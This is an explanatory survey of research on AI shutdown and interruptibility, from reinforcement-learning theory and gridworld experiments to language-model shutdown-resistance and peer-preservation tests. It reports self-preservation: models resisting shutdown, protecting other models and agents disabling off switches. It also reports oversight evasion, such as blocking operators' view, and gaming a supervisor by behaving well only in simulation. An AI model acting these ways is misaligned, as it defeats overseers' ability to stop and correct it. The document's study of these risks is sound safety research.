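Suppose the threshold is zero and the backup policy has a 2 per cent chance of crashing. The software overrides a lane change that has a 3 per cent chance of causing a crash. But if the backup policy is certain to crash, the software lets the agent act, because the agent can't do any worse.

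Wagener and colleagues proved that an optimal agent never triggers an intervention, however small the penalty, if no ordinary reward is negative and the software permits at least one action in every state. An agent that triggers an intervention gets −1 and nothing afterwards, whereas one that always takes permitted actions gets at least 0. If every action in some state triggers an intervention, the agent may still go there, because the rewards it collects on the way can outweigh the penalty. The second condition holds automatically if the backup policy uses only actions that are also available to the agent. If the backup is an external kill switch, designers have to check the condition separately.

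After training, the agent can work without the software and should be nearly as safe as the backup policy. The strength of this guarantee depends on the threshold. With a γ of 0.99, a threshold of 0.0001 can add up to 1 percentage point to the chance of failure, while a threshold of 0.01 makes the guarantee meaningless. The agent may also lose reward if the software forbids useful actions. If step rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy has a 5 per cent chance of triggering an intervention, a fully trained agent could earn up to about 5 points less than that policy, out of a maximum of 100. (The chance here is an average that gives more weight to early steps.)

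Wagener and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots and reported far fewer unsafe training attempts than with standard safe-learning methods. The resulting policies performed well and stayed safe without the intervention software.

*RLIF* (2023) applies a similar penalty when a person takes over from the agent during a task, assigning a negative reward to the states where this happens. The agent therefore learns from the person's choice of when to intervene, and it also has examples of what the person did next. If these penalties are the only reward, the agent is trained only to avoid interventions.

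Both methods teach an agent to avoid interventions, which is useful if the agent can avoid them only by behaving better. If it could also block the user's view or disconnect the controls, either would avoid the same penalty. Even software that checks every move can fail, as Saunders and colleagues found when their Road Runner agent got past a program meant to block deadly moves.

### Learning as though nobody will interrupt

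Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that would neither resist nor seek interruptions. They proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. While it lasts, the agent follows a policy chosen by the designers, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. Whether this affects what the agent learns depends on how its algorithm estimates future rewards.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

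Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q available in s′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including any interruptions.

For example, suppose a robot can stay in one room and earn 0.9 points per step, or move back and forth between two rooms and earn 1 point per step. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. Now suppose someone interrupts the robot on half of its visits to the second room and makes it take an action that earns nothing.

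Under Q-learning, the value of moving to the second room is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the target uses the best action there, whichever action the robot was forced to take. The missing reward lowers only the estimate for the forced action. Sarsa's target uses the forced action half the time, so the value of moving is at most 1.75. Staying in the first room is worth 1.8, so a robot trained with Sarsa learns to stay there, where nobody interrupts it.

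Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own policy is optimal for the task without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning can meet this definition and that ordinary Sarsa can't. Sarsa can meet it if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. Yudkowsky (2017) roughly summarises the idea in *Interruptibility* as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. If an interruption ends the run, bootstrapping as one would at a time limit has a similar effect.

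The proof for Q-learning assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can reach each one from any other. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The agent couldn't do this if every interruption took effect, so the stop button must sometimes fail. The chance that it works can rise towards 100 per cent during training, but only slowly. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button still fails about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the chance could rise faster.

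The proof also concerns the policy the agent eventually learns, so it doesn't rule out resistance to interruption earlier in training. Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but no real computer could run that agent. They didn't know whether all algorithms could be made safely interruptible, including those that search directly for a good policy.

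A safely interruptible agent doesn't change its behaviour to make interruptions unnecessary. The warehouse robot would keep going out to fetch boxes, and someone would have to carry it inside whenever it rained. If people stopped it because its reward function was wrong, it would keep trying to do the same thing. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward. They also noted that an agent should prepare for a scheduled shutdown, for example by finishing a task before 2 a.m., and that this might need a completely different solution.

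*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together, where interruptions can change the joint policy they learn.

### An off switch in a small warehouse

Leike, Martic and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) with an agent that had to cross a small grid representing a warehouse. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point per step. On the way, it had to pass through a cell where it had a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted. An interruption held it there until the episode ended after 100 steps. The agent could disable the interruptions by first taking a longer route to step on a button.

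An interrupted episode returns −100, so an agent that goes straight to the goal averages less than −25. An agent that first detours to the button that disables interruptions gets 30 if the whole trip takes 20 steps. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to press the button, although its designers would prefer it to ignore the button.

A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm that builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. The researchers trained each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

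Rainbow's result depended on how the software recorded an interruption. When an agent was interrupted while trying to move left, the test replaced its action with "up", which kept it in the same cell. The researchers had to change their program so that Rainbow learned from the "up" action. If the program had recorded "left", the agent would have learned that moving left often failed in that cell, and pressing the button would have seemed to solve the problem.

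They also removed a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several consecutive steps before using an estimate of later rewards. Those steps can include forced actions, which makes the algorithm partly on-policy. A complex algorithm labeled off-policy therefore won't necessarily ignore interruptions.

Ignoring changes to one's actions can also be harmful. In another of their tests, the agent could drink whisky for 5 points on its way to the goal, but drinking it made the agent act at random most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of doing so as if it could then go straight to the goal, which it rarely could. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's target learned to avoid the whisky.

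### When the agent's actions are changed

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms doesn't fully explain these results. The modified form of Sarsa is still on-policy, but it ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. An algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether its learning target takes the changed actions into account.

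They demonstrated this with a supervisor that tests an agent in simulation. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10 per cent of the time it gets the other task. It can complete either task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real task, while the exploit earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in the real task. Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the agent would use the exploit there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

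The table shows what four algorithms learned, with average rewards calculated from these rules. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Modified Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
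| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always worked honestly would average 1.8. None of the algorithms learned this. Q-learning and modified Sarsa kept trying to use the exploit in the real task, and the supervisor stopped them every time. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for changes to its later actions but not to the one it is choosing now. It therefore avoided the task where the supervisor would intervene, but it didn't learn the honest behavior in the simulation that would have let it do the real task.

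The evolution strategy tries whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. It found a policy that behaved well in the simulation but used the exploit in the real task. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and modified Sarsa are arguably preferable here, despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

They then repeated the off-switch and whisky tests. To make learning easier, they used a smaller grid for the whisky test and biased the drunk agent's random movements away from the goal. Q-learning and modified Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. However, individual runs of modified Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think a fixed learning rate probably caused this.

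Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which action the software records. For the off switch, it should record the action the agent actually took, so that Q-learning ignores the interruption. For the whisky, it should record the action the agent intended, so that Q-learning treats the random movements as a consequence of drinking. But this works only if the change to the agent's action depends only on what the agent would do in its current state. The supervisor's interventions in the simulation test also depend on what the agent would do in other states, so designers can't treat them as ordinary consequences of an action.

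The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action and try each combination infinitely often. They don't cover neural networks, which can apply what they learn about one state to others. Ordinary Sarsa may not even have a stable policy to converge to, because changing the policy can change when the supervisor intervenes.

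## Do these training effects carry over to being shut down?

Researchers have not shown that these training effects carry over to being shut down. No known study has varied the termination reward during training and then measured how the agent responded to shutdown. The theoretical answer is clear only for an idealised agent that always works out which action will bring the most reward. Language models have resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly when they had an unfinished task and had not been clearly told whether finishing it or allowing shutdown took priority.

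### From a training incentive to a response to shutdown

The worry that early termination teaches agents to resist shutdown assumes three things. First, the training rewards favour longer episodes. Second, the agent acquires a general disposition to avoid endings, including kinds it never met in training. Third, this disposition governs what the agent does when someone tries to shut it down in use. An agent whose rewards favour short episodes would, by the same reasoning, learn to seek shutdown.

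Reda and colleagues' walking robots, which stood still when their survival bonus was large, show how one claim can be true without another. The reward function clearly gives them an incentive to last, but they may have learned only how to keep their balance. Their observations include nothing about the computer's off switch, and none of their actions can affect it. A robot like this could avoid falling indefinitely and still have no response to shutdown.

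To test for a general disposition to avoid being stopped, researchers would have to give a trained agent a new kind of ending and see whether it avoids that too. The A2C agent that learned to disable the off switch in the small warehouse had practised with the same switch throughout its training, so its behaviour is evidence about the training incentive rather than a general disposition.

### Death for an ideal agent

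In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied agents that have no separate training phase. They started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run AIXI itself. AIXI assigns a probability to each possible next observation, and for technical reasons these probabilities can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the chance of death, meaning that the agent observes nothing further and takes no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the chance of death is 10 per cent.

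They proved that an agent that maximises value treats death of this kind like an absorbing state with zero reward, even though its design doesn't specify that reward. They then considered a simpler agent that already knows how its environment works. If no reward is negative and at least one action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. Designers could prevent this reversal by modelling death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

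The arithmetic is the same as for termination bias and survival bias, but it applies to this agent without any training episodes. The agent calculates the value of each action afresh, so the result applies to any event it recognises as its end, whether that is a fall or being switched off. Its response to shutdown therefore depends only on the range of possible rewards.

An ideal agent learning about its environment can misjudge its risk of death, because it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two possibilities, that each step carries a 10 per cent chance of death and that no step carries any. After surviving 10 steps, it gives the first possibility a probability of about 26 per cent, and after 50 steps about 0.5 per cent. Martin and colleagues proved that the ideal agent AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on the path it actually follows shrinks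 towards zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that a different action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent like this with positive rewards would avoid a shutdown it expected, but the longer it ran, the more confident it would become that it would not be shut down.

Martin and colleagues caution that agents which real computers can run may behave differently.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

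Unlike AIXI, a trained neural network isn't defined as a reward maximiser. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward changes a network's internal settings during training so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. It doesn't follow that the trained network aims at reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward.

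Suppose a robot learns to fall over because falling ends the episode and stops the step penalties. Each fall that reduces its total penalty makes the preceding motor commands more likely in similar states. There are no penalties after training, but the robot may keep falling because its network is unchanged. On Turner's account, the penalties have produced a habit. Whether that habit extends to pressing an off switch depends on how the network generalizes from falling, which designers can't determine from the sign of the step reward.

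His argument therefore weakens any prediction based on the reward function alone. A network could still learn to avoid endings without pursuing reward.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his claim to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan ahead with a model of the world. The discussion post *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes the writer Gwern's counter-claim that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. It includes a request for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms these are. Other critics argue that capable agents will plan, and that planning agents do pursue reward. They also point to language models that exploit flaws in their reward functions. These exploits are weaker evidence than they may seem, because training would reinforce an exploit that increased reward whether or not the model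 was aiming at reward.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training teaches an agent some reward function that fits the states it visited, and that every function that fits is equally likely. They then consider the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states.

For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, we can swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is close enough to 1, the agent now does better by staying on. The altered function fits the training data just as well, because the agent visited neither state during training. If there are nine states to swap with, each function that favours shutdown has at least nine counterparts that don't, so the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most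 10 per cent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He argues that if a model has learned not to steal a garden snake, it is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. It may likewise have learned from similar cases to honour a request to shut down.

But if agents generalise this well, they might also generalise from the endings of training episodes. The theorem requires that training leave the reward of the shutdown state undetermined. If an agent has been through thousands of terminations and treats shutdown as another one, it would not meet that condition. A tendency to keep episodes going could carry over to shutdown as easily as a tendency to do what people ask.

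### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

Some researchers would choose an agent's attitude to being stopped instead of leaving it to chance. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would do useful work so that people would shut it down afterwards. They argue that designers could potentially build it with reinforcement learning, and that it would have no use for some of the dangerous strategies that serve most other goals. It could also act as a tripwire, because if it gained a dangerous ability, it might reveal that ability by using it to shut itself down. Martin and colleagues had tentatively suggested a similar tripwire based on negative rewards, and warned that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

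The main objection to making an agent seek shutdown is that people usually shut a system down when it misbehaves. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until someone shuts it down. If it finishes its task in 100 steps and is then switched off, it loses 100 points. If it can alarm its operators into switching it off after 5 steps, it loses only 5. Causing worse harm might get it shut down even sooner. To prevent this, designers would have to ensure that doing the task honestly is the fastest way to get shut down in every situation the agent could meet.

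Defenders reply that any goal that depends on what people do carries a similar risk. That is partly right, but few other goals are so directly connected to causing harm. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that their proposal can overcome the related risk that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. Critics add that users would have a reason to remove the goal, and that the altered agents would be the ones that kept running.

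Training could also fail to instil the goal of shutting down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* points out that an agent might earn reward just for taking steps towards shutdown. It could then put off shutdown indefinitely to keep collecting that reward, like the Montezuma's Revenge agent on its ladder.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

An agent that neither avoids nor seeks shutdown is hard to design. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers agents that can influence whether someone presses a shutdown button. It proves that, under assumptions that look harmless, such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without it, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

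If designers make the agent value a two-step episode and a three-step episode exactly equally, adding one coin to the longer episode is enough to make the agent prefer it.

Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't account for a person asking the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and it gives an agent that cares about human wishes a further reason to comply. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. This objection assumes that the agent already cares what people want, whereas Thornley is looking for a safeguard that works if training has failed to produce such an agent.

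Thornley's proposed safeguard is an agent with preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent prefers four coins to two if both trajectories last three steps. But it has no preference between any two-step trajectory and any three-step one, however many coins the longer one offers, and it picks between them at random. Adding a coin to one of them doesn't change this, whereas it would give an ordinarily indifferent agent a preference.

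Because real choices involve chance, the proposal relies on a further step. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains that, together with other plausible conditions, these preferences imply that the agent will never accept lower scores to make one length more likely than another. Suppose early and late shutdown are equally likely, and the agent will score 4 points if shutdown is early and 10 if it is late. It can interfere to cut the chance of early shutdown to 10 per cent, but doing so lowers the two scores to 3 and 8. An ordinary agent interferes, because its expected score rises from 7 to 7.5. A neutral agent disregards the change in probabilities and adds up the scores for the two lengths. It gets 14 for not interfering and 11 for interfering, so it does not interfere.

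### Training for neutrality

Ordinary rewards do not produce such an agent, since a longer episode usually offers more to collect. The Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, removes this advantage. The agent plays the same small game many times without being able to remember earlier rounds. Its reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

In the first factor, λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current round, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current game's length, and k is the number of lengths available. This factor reduces the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. The second factor is the coin's value, c, divided by m, the most that the agent could collect in a game of the length it has chosen. Dividing by m makes the best play score the same at any length.

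Suppose a game lasts two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing a button adds a third step, which makes a coin worth 4 reachable. With a λ of 0.9, the best play in the first round earns 1 point at either length. In the second round, repeating the same length earns 0.95 points and switching earns 1.05. After two rounds at the same length, a third at that length earns 0.90 and switching earns 1.11. An agent with memory could alternate between the two lengths, but an agent without memory does best by choosing each length half the time.

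In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents this way to move around a grid. The agents learned to vary the episode length and to collect coins well at whichever length they chose.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the test to neural networks, training agents on 976 grids with PPO and A2C and testing them on 200 new ones. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each of two lengths with equal probability, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 on both. On the new grids, they were 11 per cent (PPO) and 18 per cent (A2C) more useful than agents with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents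 from overfitting to the training grids.

This measure of usefulness doesn't count what an agent gives up by choosing a short game. In the example with two coins, a neutral agent collects 3 points on average and an ordinary one collects 4. If the distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. Thorstad argues that this loss can grow without limit and may not be justified unless shutdown resistance is a serious danger. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley has argued that neutral agents could still be useful in the everyday sense when outcomes are uncertain, but the experiments have not tested this.

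A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, applies DReST to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of 2,048 training questions offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. Before training, Qwen chose the longer options with a probability of 99.5 per cent and Llama with 79 per cent. After training, both probabilities were close to 50 per cent on new tasks, and the models still chose the good options.

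The researchers then asked 500 questions of a different kind, in which the model could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. As in the example with 7 and 7.5 points, interfering always raised the expected score.

| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of interfering | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
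| Questions on which interfering was the most likely choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

More randomness alone would have pushed these averages towards 50 per cent, but Llama's averages moved further away. However, Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown in a control test where the delay improved its score at every length. It may have learned to avoid delaying shutdown in general, rather than only when the delay lowers its score. Qwen followed the predicted pattern more closely.

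Of the studies found, this one comes closest to changing how training rewards episode length and then testing for shutdown behaviour. However, the researchers compared each trained model with the original, not with a model trained on the same questions under an ordinary reward, so part of the change could come from the extra training. The models answered written questions about hypothetical shutdowns, and nobody interrupted them during a task. The reward also depended on choices between episode lengths, whereas a termination reward is given when an episode ends in one particular way.

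### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen leading language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

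Telling the models in advance to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate instead rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. The placement of the instruction may explain the difference. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), models resisted more when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

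*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and suspected that the model could not tell whether the order to solve the problems or the order to shut down took priority. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. The table shows results from 1,000 trials of each version.

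| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| That shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three versions, in 500 trials each. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication published by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, confirmed the effect of the clearer instructions on o4-mini.

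The model's written reasoning fits this explanation. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Palisade's clarifications worked less well, even in DeepMind's version of the test. DeepMind concluded that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival. Its researchers don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere.

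Critics who commented on the post drew a different lesson. They said that a model resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what worries them, because the same reasoning applies to almost any goal and a clear instruction only outweighs it in that case. Another commenter replied that a narrow tendency to protect the current task is enough to explain the results, without a general tendency, perhaps produced by reinforcement learning, for the model to preserve itself whenever it has the choice.

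The trials in which shutdown came after the task are the most direct test of a general aversion to endings. A model with a strong aversion should resist shutdown in these trials too, and none did. The trials can't rule out a weak aversion, because the models also had a clear instruction to stop and no reason to disobey it.

According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade's researchers have suggested that training contributes to the resistance, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may reward models for getting around obstacles. That would give models an incentive to finish the task, which is different from survival bias. A model rewarded for a correct answer gains nothing by continuing after it has given one, so this incentive would lead it to resist shutdown during the task and comply afterwards, as in DeepMind's results. None of these experiments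 changed the training, so they can't establish that it was the cause.

### Tests on 2026 models

The models in those tests date from 2025. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests seven newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, by inserting a request to stop into the record of an ordinary task. Each model receives six versions of the request at ten points in 150 programming tasks and recorded work sessions, which makes 63,000 trials in all. Varying the timing could help to distinguish a tendency to resist stopping from a tendency to finish the task, which should matter less once the work is done. In two of the three sets of tasks, however, the models only respond to a recorded history, and the software doesn't carry out their commands.

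*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also acted to protect other models from shutdown at least some of the time. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with.

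Survival bias can't easily explain why a model would protect another model from shutdown, because switching off the second model doesn't cut off the first one's rewards. The models may have learned from human writing to protect a colleague, or they may have treated doing so as part of their role in the scenario. Either influence could also affect how a model responds to its own shutdown, so a language model's resistance to shutdown is not by itself evidence of what its training episodes rewarded.

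The two sets of results also differ on how much the wording of the task matters. Fortune describes work at Google DeepMind in which scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. The researchers found that businesses rarely use such language. Song, whose team ran the peer-preservation experiments, told Fortune that their prompts had not stressed any goal.

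### Changing the training instead of the prompt

A few studies have linked differences in training to what language models say or do about shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Human feedback rewards many qualities of an answer at once, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of how episodes end.

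*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a more targeted experiment, in which researchers trained models on short written answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. One answer, to a question about whether the model is alive, goes on to explain what shutdown would lose, such as accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement or deactivation, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. A separate model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. Models trained on answers like the one about being alive showed the strongest self-preservation.

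A disposition learned in training can therefore shape how a model responds to shutdown in new situations. But the training text stated that disposition explicitly and gave reasons for it. An agent whose episodes end when it breaks a rule receives only a reward value and a reset, and would have to form any general view of being stopped from those signals.
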